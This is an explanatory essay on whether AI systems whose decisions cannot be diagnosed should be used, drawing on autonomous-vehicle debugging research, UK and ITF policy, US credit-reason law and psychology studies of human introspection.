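# Should an AI system be used if its decisions cannot be diagnosed?

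## What does it mean to diagnose an AI system's decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars and help doctors read medical scans. Most of them learn their behaviour from data, and when one fails, its makers sometimes cannot establish why. Under the precondition rule, nobody may use a system unless its decisions can be diagnosed, meaning that someone can establish the cause of a particular decision or failure well enough to correct it or predict when it will recur. Critics who make the double standard argument reply that drivers, pilots and doctors are opaque too, that it is a mistake to demand more transparency of machines than of the people they replace, and that a proven record matters more than an explanation. Both positions are unclear until someone defines diagnosis, and engineers, standards bodies and crash investigators do not all mean the same thing by it.

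### Written rules and learned weights

A person writes every step of a conventional program. A braking routine might contain a line that makes the car brake if it will reach an obstacle in its path in under two seconds. If the car brakes late, an engineer can find the line, see that two seconds is too short, and often find out who chose the number.

A neural network does the same job without such a line. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f: output = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The first layer might receive the pixels of a camera image, and the last might output the probability that a cyclist is ahead. To set the weights, a training algorithm runs an example through the network, measures the error in the answer,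 adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and deeper layers faces, though nobody codes those patterns by hand. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but not the weights, so there is no one to ask why a weight has the value it has.

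The main obstacle is therefore opacity rather than secrecy. A draft specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) separates these two meanings of "black box". A closed box gives outsiders only its outputs. An opaque box does not hold its criteria in a form that people can understand, and even a developer with access to every weight may face one, because millions of parameters are not usually intelligible to anybody. The dispute is about black boxes in the second sense, where people can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. The opposite is an inherently interpretable model, such as a short points score, which is simple or structured enough that its own form shows how each input affects the output.

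Driverless cars usually combine trained networks with ordinary code. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes the common modular design of perception (what is around the car), localisation (where the car is), planning (where it should go next) and control (steering and speed). Trained networks do much of the perception, and ordinary code does much of the rest. The ordinary code also fails. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, cites Garcia and colleagues, who found 499 bugs in two driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and sorted them into 13 root causes. People wrote the faulty lines, but the average fix still changed 104 lines, according to Shaw and colleagues.

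### Diagnosis and the terms around it

Engineers were diagnosing faults long before neural networks, and two of their definitions of diagnosis do not require finding the fault's cause. Electropedia's entry *fault diagnosis* (2015), part of the IEC's online vocabulary, requires only that someone "identify and characterize the fault"; a note adds that the diagnosis may also give the fault's location or cause. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from IFAC, the control engineers' international federation, is more detailed, requiring the fault's kind, size, location and time of detection.

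Both definitions assume that something is broken, which may be false for a learned system. The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, observes in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that an automated car can behave dangerously while operating exactly as its designers intended, for instance by turning into a bicycle lane with every part in working order. Listing faulty parts can't explain such a failure, so the definition at the start of this section refers instead to causes, and to knowing enough to correct the failure or foresee the next one. Diagnosability is how far, how reliably and how fast people can make such a diagnosis.

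Interpretability and explainability are often confused. Interpretability is the degree to which people can give the internal workings of a model a meaning they understand. ITF takes its wording from the German standard DIN SPEC 92001-3, which describes the property "that elements or features can be assigned meanings". Explainability is the capacity of a system to convey the factors that led to a result in terms its audience understands. For this ITF uses the 2022 standard ISO/IEC 22989, under which a system should express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" so that humans can understand them. The later specification by ISO/IEC (2025) places more emphasis on the audience, since the system must enable "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the field uses these terms inconsistently, and they use "explainability" as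 the umbrella term.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards, and it may not match how the system reached the decision. The draft ISO/IEC specification distinguishes a rationale, which names causes that did affect the decision, from a justification, which names considerations that would have been enough to reach it, whether or not they played a part. Either can be the basis of an explanation under the specification, but only a rationale can amount to a diagnosis. One tool that Shaw and colleagues describe divides responsibility for a lane-changing model's decision among the model's inputs. When several divisions are valid, the tool picks the one that spreads responsibility most evenly. This may be a sensible convention, but how evenly a division spreads responsibility is not evidence of what caused the lane change.

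Diagnosing a system's decisions is different from verification, which means showing that the system meets its requirements. A car can pass ten thousand braking tests without anyone knowing how its network recognises a bicycle, and a full diagnosis of one crash does not show that the repaired car meets any requirement. Three of ITF's four questions for assessing driverless cars concern how the car performs in typical traffic, in situations absent from training, and when it has to fall back on a safe manoeuvre. The fourth is whether people could identify the cause of an accident and make improvements.

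People can also predict when a system will fail without diagnosing why. ITF cites a comparison of eight pedestrian detectors by Li and colleagues (2024), in which the proportion of children the detectors missed was 20% higher than the proportion of adults. A city could act on that figure near schools immediately, even though the cause has not been established. ITF suggests the cause may be how well the detectors perform in different scenes, bias in the training data, or both.

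### Four depths: a car that brakes too late

Suppose a driverless car is going 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, on a city street when a cyclist towing a trailer rides across its lane 40 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so it must start braking within a little under two seconds to avoid a collision. It starts after 2.3 seconds, with 8 metres left, and hits the cyclist at roughly 32 km/h.

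The shallowest diagnosis establishes what the car sensed and did. In its logs, the cyclist appears in the camera image from the start but not in the list of detected objects until 1.9 seconds, and the brake command comes at 2.3 seconds. In 2019, Betz and colleagues explained the crash of an autonomous race car this way, working through its logs by hand. Although a timeline doesn't repair the software, it lets the company turn the event into a test for every later version and gives the operator grounds to take the cars off that street.

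To find out which component failed, engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator, replace the perception module's output with the correct one (cyclist, 40 metres, time zero) and rerun it. If the car now stops in time, perception was at fault; if it still brakes late, engineers would next suspect planning or control. Wan and colleagues' tool, one of those Shaw and colleagues review, uses counterfactual tests like this to find the responsible module and then the particular message from it that caused the failure. This is difficult because faults early in a perception system spread through the later stages, as *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes. Each module also runs hundreds or thousands of times during one drive, and every output changes what the sensors pick up next.

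Late recognition can also have ordinary causes. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces delays in perception to overloaded processors, memory bottlenecks and timing problems in sensor data, and missed objects to degraded input, components out of sync with one another, or a network that generalises poorly. If an overloaded processor caused the delay, the trailer played no part in it, and the diagnosis can stop at the component. Engineers fix the scheduling or fit a faster chip. When the cause lies in the trained network, "perception" does little more than locate the fault. The company can replace the network or add a second sensor check alongside it without knowing what was wrong inside.

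Some cars use end-to-end systems, in which trained models do everything from sensor input to driving command, so there are no separate modules to tell apart. Shaw and colleagues left such systems out of their review partly because many debugging techniques need access to internal modules. Even so, it is sometimes possible to make a rough division between missing information and a failure to use it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) tests whether information about a scene is present in a model's internal activity when the model answers a question about that scene incorrectly. On one spatial task at five metres, InternVL3.5 scored close to chance, while a simple classifier reading the model's last layer was almost perfect. The paper calls this a cognitive failure, because the information was present but the model did not use it, and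 suggests changing the training strategy. For a perceptual failure, where the information is missing, it suggests improving the part of the model that encodes images.

A third depth of diagnosis identifies what in the scene made the car brake late for this cyclist. Shaw and colleagues define the task formally as finding a minimal subset E′ of the set of things in the scene, E, under which the failure f still occurs. Arcaini and colleagues do this by removing other vehicles one at a time and leaving out any whose absence makes no difference. On the invented street, engineers delete a parked van, then raise the evening sun, and the car still brakes late each time. When they delete the trailer, the car stops in time. They would need to run each variant more than once, because simulators are not fully deterministic and can give different results for the same scenario.

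A quicker but weaker way to get this kind of answer is to ask an AI model. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a model video from six viewpoints and the car's planned path, and asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision. The output is a yes or no with a confidence score, such as 0.8. This is a reasonable way to sort many crashes, but the answer for any single crash remains a hypothesis until somebody changes the suspect feature and runs the scene again.

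Once the operator knows that the cars have trouble with trailers, it can keep them off routes where trailers are common, and engineers can write a rule by hand that treats any unrecognised moving object in the lane as an obstacle. This is also the first level of diagnosis that lets anyone predict where the next collision is likely, on another street and with another car running the same software.

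The fourth depth is the gap in training that made trailers a problem. The training images may have contained very few trailers, or labellers may have marked the bicycle and trailer as two objects, one of them parked. The gap may also have opened later through distribution shift, in which the cases a system handles in use come to differ from those it was trained and tested on. For example, trailers might have become popular in the city after the company collected its images. To test a suspected gap, engineers retrain the network with trailers added and everything else the same, then run the scene again. If the car still brakes late, they have identified the wrong gap.

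The repair at this depth is to collect new data, correct labels and retrain. This can prevent failures that have not happened yet, since whoever finds that trailers are scarce in the data will probably check wheelchairs and handcarts as well. But it is expensive, and because retraining can shift weights throughout the network, the company has to repeat tests that the old version had passed. Engineers can instead patch selected weights, which can repair a network even if nobody has found the gap in its training data. Shaw and colleagues warn that automated repairs can fit the test cases too closely and cause new faults elsewhere.

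None of these depths of diagnosis required anyone to follow the arithmetic through the weights. Methods for looking inside a network may shorten the search, but most of the work above consists of changing something and observing the result, which people can do with a black box. A system can be opaque and still diagnosable, at least to some depth, by someone with a simulator, the training data and enough time.

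### When people need a diagnosis, and which people

Before a system is approved, engineers have plenty of time and can rerun a failed test as often as they like. Research has focused more on this stage than on systems already in use. Shaw and colleagues searched a decade of work on debugging driverless cars, screened 2,000 papers and kept 15, excluding general research on explainable AI. Seven of the 15 deal with faults during development and five with failures of systems in use.

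During operation, there is no time to diagnose the cause of a problem. A car 40 metres from a cyclist needs a warning that its perception is unreliable and a safe action to take next. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that flags scenes unlike the training data and switches the car to a simpler method that detects objects by their geometry. The monitor does not establish why the scene is difficult, but it records the sensor data and perception results, which engineers can study later and use for retraining.

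After a failure, a recording of the incident may be the only evidence available. Many diagnostic tools need a scene that can be replayed in simulation, and rebuilding a real street in simulation takes work. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* therefore aims to rank likely causes from the recording alone. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from those that people need while operating a system.

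The people who want a diagnosis also want different things from it. For the late-braking car, their needs might look like this:

| Who | What they want to know | Depth that would serve | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What to change so that it does not recur | Down to the training gap | Before the next software release |
| Regulator | Whether every car with this software has the same problem | The feature of the scene, at least | Before approval, or within days of a crash |
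| Operator | Whether to run the cars tonight | The timeline, and the feature of the scene if anyone knows it | Hours |
| Investigator | What led to the collision and what would prevent another | Component and scene, and training if the company opens its data | Months |
| Person harmed | What happened and who answers for it | Timeline and component, in plain words | In time to bring a claim |

People differ in what they can access as well as in what they need to diagnose a decision. ITF points out that the companies making or operating the cars understand the data their vehicles generate, but outsiders rarely see it. Models that people can examine after a crash may also expose trade secrets, so ITF suggests that an independent regulator or a third party could run investigations and reveal only what safety requires.

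Whether the late-braking car can be diagnosed therefore depends partly on who is trying. Its maker might trace the collision to missing trailers within a month, while the cyclist's lawyer might never learn more than what is in the logs. The use also matters, including the operating domain (the places, speeds and weather for which the designers built the car and the authorities approved it), because late braking is a different problem at walking pace on a closed site. So the question must specify the use for which the system is unfit, who must be able to diagnose it, in how much depth, and how soon.

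## Why might a system that cannot be diagnosed be unfit for use?

The main argument for the precondition rule is about repair. Dangerous machines fail sooner or later, and the people who run them have to stop the same failure from happening again. The argument goes like this:

1. A system fit for dangerous work must be correctable when it fails.
2. Reliable correction requires finding the cause of the failure.
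3. Some AI systems do not allow anyone to find the cause.
4. Those systems are therefore unfit for dangerous work.

The ITF says in its 2025 recommendations on automated vehicles that if designers build AI systems so that people can see how specific inputs led to specific decisions, "identified risks do not resurface".

The conclusion covers only dangerous work, so it does not apply to an opaque film recommender. It also follows only if "correctable" in the first premise means reliably correctable, since otherwise a system fixed by luck would count as correctable. With that reading, the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Two other arguments, one about foreseeing failures and one about giving people reasons, do not depend on these premises.

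### Correcting a system or fencing it in

The first premise is more plausible for software than for people. Other drivers may not repeat one driver's misjudgement of a bicycle trailer, but if a driverless car makes that mistake, every car running the same software will probably make it in the same conditions until somebody changes something. ITF distinguishes systems that resist failure, systems that recover from it and systems that improve after it. Experts at its roundtable favoured systems that improve, because a car that merely recovers goes back to the condition that allowed the crash.

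A company can sometimes contain a fault without correcting it, though. Google's image recognition software could not distinguish Black people from gorillas, and Google had still not fixed the problem nearly three years after it came to light. The House of Lords' *AI in the UK*, a report published by its AI committee in April 2018, records that the company had instead disabled searches for gorillas in products such as Google Photos. The committee used the case to illustrate how hard such faults are to fix. Containing this one was easy because engineers could block a single word and hardly anybody needed the blocked function, whereas a carmaker whose software fails to recognise cyclists can't remove them from the road.

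One response to a fault is to restrict where and how fast a self-driving car drives. ITF gives the example of a car that lowers its top speed after losing a long-range forward sensor. The most extreme response is to switch the system off, which helps only if there is a safe way to stop. A passenger's kill switch could leave the car stranded somewhere dangerous, so ITF describes linking the switch to a routine that slows the car, steers it to a safe place and contacts a control centre. Someone also has to take over the system's work. For example, a hospital that withdraws a faulty AI scan reader needs enough radiologists to read the scans.

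The first premise is therefore too strong. If a system is dangerous, people must be able to correct it, or else contain it without more disruption than its users can bear. A warehouse robot might meet that condition without any diagnosis if anyone can stop it with a button and people can do its job by hand for a week. Software that dispatches a city's ambulances probably would not, because every hour without it could lead to deaths.

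### Removing a failure without knowing its cause

The second premise is false if taken literally. Engineers can remove a failure they do not understand by retraining the network, adding a safeguard that does not depend on the network, or limiting the conditions in which the system is used. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia told the House of Lords committee that people already use systems every day that are too complex to understand as a whole. He proposed breaking a system into pieces, testing whether each does what people expect, and acting if it does not.

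The car in the previous section was going 50 km/h when a cyclist with a trailer crossed 40 metres ahead, and it started braking after 2.3 seconds. Nobody has found out why it reacts late, but the operator could cap its speed at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, without fixing the fault. The car would then cover about 19 metres before braking and 5 metres while braking, so it would stop about 16 metres short of the cyclist.

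That result depends on the delay staying near 2.3 seconds. At 30 km/h the car must start braking within 4.2 seconds, and engineers who don't know what caused the first delay have little basis for ruling out a five-second delay. They could guard against one with a separate emergency brake that uses radar and a few lines of ordinary code. The brake would need its own testing, but it would work the same way whatever had gone wrong in the network.

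Retraining is harder to trust when nobody knows what caused the failure. Suppose a self-driving car brakes late in one of every thousand encounters with cyclists, and the company retrains the network without knowing why. If the retraining achieved nothing, and encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no late braking in the next n encounters is (1 − 1/1000)ⁿ. That is 37% for 1,000 encounters, and it takes about 3,000 to bring it down to 5%. Now suppose engineers have traced the failure to trailers, and the old software braked late in nine out of ten scenes with a trailer. If the retraining achieved nothing, the chance of seeing no late braking in three such scenes is only 1 in 1,000. Because the engineers know which scenes to test, they can be confident in the repair after an afternoon in the simulator.

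The company could instead test the retrained network on the exact scene of the collision, but the network may handle that scene and little else. ITF has the same worry about official tests, because manufacturers might tune their cars to an authority's fixed scenarios and leave them much less safe in other situations. To check that the network can handle other scenes, engineers have to vary the light, the street and the cyclist, and see whether the late braking comes back. If they do this well, they will diagnose the problem by discovering that it comes back with trailers.

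People can repair a system without diagnosing the fault. But without an independent safeguard to fall back on, they will struggle to show that the repair worked unless they diagnose the fault or run a very large number of tests.

### How much of the cause people must be able to find

Few AI systems are completely impossible to diagnose. The House of Lords committee wrote that the developers of deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers) "cannot always be sure" which factors led to a decision. ITF wrote that the reason for a harmful decision "may not be explainable or discoverable", but neither body wrote that this is true of every decision.

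The third premise can therefore mean two things. If finding the cause means following a decision through the weights, the premise is true of nearly every large neural network, and the argument would rule out all of them for dangerous work, including pedestrian detectors whose failures engineers can trace to a feature of the scene. If it means finding any cause at all, even a late entry in a log, the premise is true of hardly any system, and the argument rules out almost nothing. People need to find only enough of the cause to make the repair, and for the late-braking car, knowing that trailers cause the problem is probably enough.

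Diagnosability comes in degrees, so a system is unfit for a particular job if people cannot diagnose its failures deeply enough, or soon enough, for that job. This standard is more reasonable than calling every system that cannot be diagnosed unfit, but it is harder to apply, because a regulator has to decide before most of the failures have happened. A maker that has traced the causes of forty of its system's last fifty faults may still be unable to trace the cause of the next one.

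Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, distinguished two kinds of transparency in evidence to the House of Lords committee. With ex ante transparency, people can explain how a system makes decisions before anyone uses it. With ex post transparency, they can only find out afterwards, by testing the system in the same circumstances. Reed thought that requiring advance explanations of every decision could limit innovation, and that society might do without them where the benefits were large and money could compensate for any loss. He would still require transparency where a system put fundamental rights at risk.

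The repair argument requires only ex post transparency, since nobody can repair a failure before it happens. But this transparency does not protect people who are on the road the first time a failure happens.

### Failures nobody has tested for

The foresight argument is about those first failures. Developers can test a system on only a finite number of cases, and ITF considers it next to impossible to assemble data covering every situation a car will meet. According to the argument, only someone who knows how the system works can predict what it will do in the rest. For example, an engineer who knows how a bridge's beams share the load can predict how the bridge will carry a lorry heavier than any that has crossed it.

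ITF describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to recognise stop signs with very high confidence, except when a sign had a yellow sticky note on it, in which case the network classified it as a speed limit sign. Testers could have shown this network a million clean stop signs without finding the flaw, but anyone who knew about the sticky note could have predicted the failure. The researchers had planted that flaw, but in another case, a few black and white stickers placed in a computed pattern made a network misclassify a stop sign as a 45 mph limit sign.

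Still, testing can reveal failures in advance even when nobody knows how a system works. Randomised test scenarios, which ITF recommends, can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The comparison of pedestrian detectors in the previous section found a gap in detection between children and adults without anyone looking inside a network, although somebody first had to think of comparing the two groups. Knowing how a system works is also not always enough to prevent failures. People wrote every line of the faulty code in Apollo and Autoware, and still missed hundreds of bugs.

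Operators can also prepare for surprises without foreseeing them. ITF suggests that a car should slow down and pull over when the road markings disappear, whatever the reason. It expects cars to have particular trouble with emergency roadworks, police operations and diplomatic convoys, where an experienced driver works out the situation from context. A precaution like pulling over works only if the car detects that the scene is unusual, and a network that reads a stop sign as a speed limit with high confidence gives no such warning.

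Experts from the University of Edinburgh told the House of Lords committee that decisions made by deep learning are "completely unintelligible", and that authorities should therefore license critical systems only if they pass standardised tests, regardless of the mechanism inside. How much a good test record can prove depends partly on statistics. But the sticky note is a reason to doubt any test whose contents the maker knows in advance, and to permit only uses close to the tested cases when nobody can say how the system works.

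### The rule in Parliament and in transport policy

The House of Lords committee heard these views and adopted a two-part version of the precondition rule. One part concerns safety-critical uses. The committee concluded that some of these uses require technical transparency, which means that experts can understand how a system's makers put it together. It said regulators should have the power to require more transparent forms of AI "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy", but it did not propose a general ban. The committee accepted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some existing systems and would not help in many cases.

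The loss of accuracy that the committee was prepared to accept means more accidents at first, but it may be worth accepting if transparency makes repair easier. Suppose that an opaque system causes 10 accidents every year, while a transparent one causes 15 in its first year, and engineers who can trace those accidents reduce the number by a fifth each year. The transparent system causes fewer accidents per year from the third year on, but its total stays higher until the sixth. If retraining also improves the opaque system, the transparent one may never catch up. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that transparency need not reduce accuracy, because interpretable models are often just as accurate.

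The other part of the committee's rule is much broader. The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could have "a substantial impact on an individual's life" unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. For deep neural networks, this might mean delaying some uses until somebody finds an alternative. The committee left detailed guidance to a planned government centre for data ethics, working with standards bodies and other experts.

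A requirement that AI systems explain their decisions covers far more than dangerous work, and an explanation that a system generates is not the same as a diagnosis. A car that gave a fluent but false account of its braking might pass if nobody checked the account against what happened inside the car, while one that gave no explanations would fail even if engineers could trace each of its crashes in a simulator within a day. The second car would be easier to repair.

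Ministers did not take up the broader part of the recommendation. In the UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), they argued that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI and so deny patients an important part of their care. The health department objected to the recommendation's scope because many diagnostic tools would rely on deep learning. It preferred methods that "mitigate or bypass the black box problem", such as showing how much weight an algorithm gives to each input, or using counterfactuals, which identify a change in the input that would have changed the result. A minister, Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament that since February 2024 British government departments have had to publish details of their algorithmic tools, including how the tools make decisions and what human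 oversight there is. Departments can meet this requirement even when nobody can diagnose the tools they describe.

ITF addresses its recommendation to public authorities, which are free to ignore it, and limits it to automated transport, mainly road vehicles. It recommends designing AI systems so that people can tell which inputs led to a given decision, and how. This design principle doesn't ban vehicles that fall short of it. Elsewhere in the report, ITF asks for explainable AI "to the maximum extent possible" and advises authorities against making explainability central to their assessments. It proposes making explainability one part of a wider framework for quickly identifying and correcting harmful outcomes. This softer form of the recommendation is easier to defend, because ITF accepts that the reasons for some harmful decisions may be impossible to discover, and a strict rule would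 ban any car that might make such a decision.

### Reasons for people who are refused or harmed

One argument is that people are owed reasons for decisions about them, whether or not those reasons help prevent accidents. If a bank's software turns down a loan, the applicant has a claim to know why, even if the software is accurate and never needs repair.

US law has for decades required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The requirement is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion and sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that regulates consumer lending, explained the requirement's purposes in a document about algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders who know they will have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. Applicants who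 know the reasons can try to improve their credit standing, or correct any false information the lender relied on.

The argument is weaker for people hurt in accidents. ITF warns that unexplained decisions complicate product liability and civil and criminal responsibility, and that existing law is ill-suited to vehicles driven by AI. But an insurer can pay an injured cyclist without knowing why the car braked late, and many cyclists might prefer a quick payment to a long investigation. Money is a poor substitute for an explanation when a judge consults a software risk score before deciding on parole. The House of Lords committee noted that this was already happening in several US states.

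Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and may not just reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official interpretation that the CFPB quotes, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered", but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out, for example, that a notice may say "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". An engineer could not repair a model with so little information. The duty is the same whether a clerk or an algorithm makes the decision, so the double standard argument does not work against it.

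In the 2022 circular, the CFPB applied these requirements to black-box models. Lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own methods was no defence. The CFPB did not rule out post-hoc explanations, but it warned that they only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to check the accuracy of the approximation, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. The CFPB presented this as existing law, whereas the House of Lords committee and ITF were making recommendations. The duty to give reasons arose only when a lender refused credit or a higher limit, closed an account or worsened its terms. A lender could still use a largely opaque model if it could accurately name the factors behind each such decision.

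The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons: it would now issue guidance only where necessary and where this reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and companies had no strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It also said that much of its past guidance conflicted with the statutes, but neither of its two examples was the circular on algorithms. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

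The withdrawal left the underlying law in place. Under the U.S. Code, an applicant turned down by a lender is entitled to a statement of reasons. The lender can send one automatically or tell the applicant how to request it, and the statement is sufficient "only if it contains the specific reasons" (as reproduced by OpenJurist). Regulation B did change in July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, which concern discrimination claims based on unequal effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. None of them removes the duty to give reasons, and the CFPB still states in its official interpretation that a creditor "must disclose the principal reasons" for a refusal.

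A lender that cannot find out why its model refused somebody therefore still cannot write a lawful notice, so it probably cannot lawfully keep using that model to refuse people. But this is now an inference from the statute and the regulation. No current official document states it, and the agency that once did has promised to enforce less. Consumers' lawyers can still make this argument in court, and the National Consumer Law Center (2025) has published advice on using the withdrawn documents there.

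## Are human decision-makers any easier to diagnose?

The precondition rule would keep a driverless car off the road if nobody could find out why it brakes late, but nobody can trace a human driver's late braking through the brain either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, rejects their argument, but restates it in two premises:

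1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, the demand that opaque AI be more transparent is mistaken.

Together, these imply that the demand is mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations, but they question what kind people should expect. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by how a thing's parts work together, and by beliefs and desires. If a friend asks why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, the useful answer is that she is saving for a house, not an account of her neurons. As far as Zerilli and colleagues know, nobody has required a human decision-maker to explain how the parts of their brain produced a decision. They conclude that an algorithm's decisions should require only the kind of explanation given for Mary's. For instance, an insurer that uses a model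 could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest price if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night.

On this view, the House of Lords committee was wrong to ask for more transparent AI in medicine, law and finance even at the expense of accuracy, because doctors, judges and lenders cannot offer that transparency themselves.

Most of these examples are decisions about people, and the explanation is for the person affected. The remark about night driving may satisfy a customer, but a comparable remark about the car that hit the cyclist would not help an engineer repair it. The double standard argument is therefore a more direct reply to the demand for reasons than to the repair argument. It answers the repair argument only if human failures are as hard to diagnose as machine failures.

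### What people know about their own decisions

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise partly with examples from professional life. A loan officer may decide within seconds, based on how much they like the applicant. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards, and the written reasons will describe the precedent. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, so that part of the decision receives little scrutiny.

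The experimental evidence goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. A similar study, in which 378 people judged four different nightgowns, also found a preference for the item on the right.

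People can also name a cause that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, though it had no detectable effect on them. An accident investigator who relied on such reports could spend weeks investigating a distraction that didn't contribute to the accident.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering what did. In several experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation made much the same mistakes as the participants. The theory allows for accurate explanations when the real cause is obvious and plausible, so a driver who says she stopped because the light was changing is probably right.

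These experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and position may have been only one cause of their choice. Psychologists who reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Bellows found clear evidence that its participants had access to their own mental processes. In 1984, Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports as a rich source of data when researchers combine them with other evidence.

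*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that sceptics of introspection have tested the wrong thing. They ask people what caused a mental process, when introspection is about the process itself, and they confuse introspection with reasoning and memory. This objection may defend introspection, but it does little for diagnosis, because an investigator needs to know the cause and the shoppers could not identify it by any method.

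In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues remark that the 1977 article is perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had already devised a way to catch individuals giving false reasons, whereas the older experiments mostly revealed patterns across groups. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

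Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including everyone who said later that they had noticed something raised the detection rate to no more than 26%. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for faces they had chosen and faces they had not. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it.

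The same group repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010). Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. This supports the earlier result, although a replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence. A bigger limitation is that nothing depended on these choices. People who cannot keep track of which face they preferred may still know why they overtook a lorry. Neither experiment tested trained professionals on their own work.

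In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked online participants to rate their own understanding of how a judge assesses the risk of reoffending, a recruiter assesses video interviews, or a radiologist reads scans. Other participants rated their understanding of an algorithm doing the same job. The scale ran from 1 (no understanding) to 7 (complete understanding), and half of the participants had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating.

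| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

When participants had to explain the decision process, their ratings of how well they understood it fell much more for people than for algorithms, and most of the gap disappeared. Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does the same. In a further experiment, asking participants to describe how they differed from a radiologist greatly reduced their illusion of understanding the radiologist.

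This helps explain why opaque algorithms worry people more than opaque professionals do. But the participants were members of the public rating their own understanding, and their ratings do not measure how much a hospital could find out about a radiologist's mistake. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it may harm society to hold an opaque but more accurate algorithm to a higher standard of transparency than a less accurate person. The British Psychological Society notes that the algorithm's greater accuracy is an important condition.

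The evidence supports part of the first premise. People are unreliable at reporting subtle influences on their quick choices, and they can be confident when they are wrong. But Nisbett and Wilson found out why the shoppers favoured one pair of stockings by comparing choices across positions, without relying on the shoppers' explanations. Engineers similarly find out what makes a car brake late by changing the scene. Both people and machines can therefore be diagnosed to some depth even when they are opaque.

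### Reasons that people have to live up to

Explaining a decision can affect the explainer's next decision. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, uses this to attack the first premise. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires somebody with none, colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid that, she will tend to apply the reason she gave, even if it was not her real reason the first time, so it becomes a more accurate guide to her later decisions.

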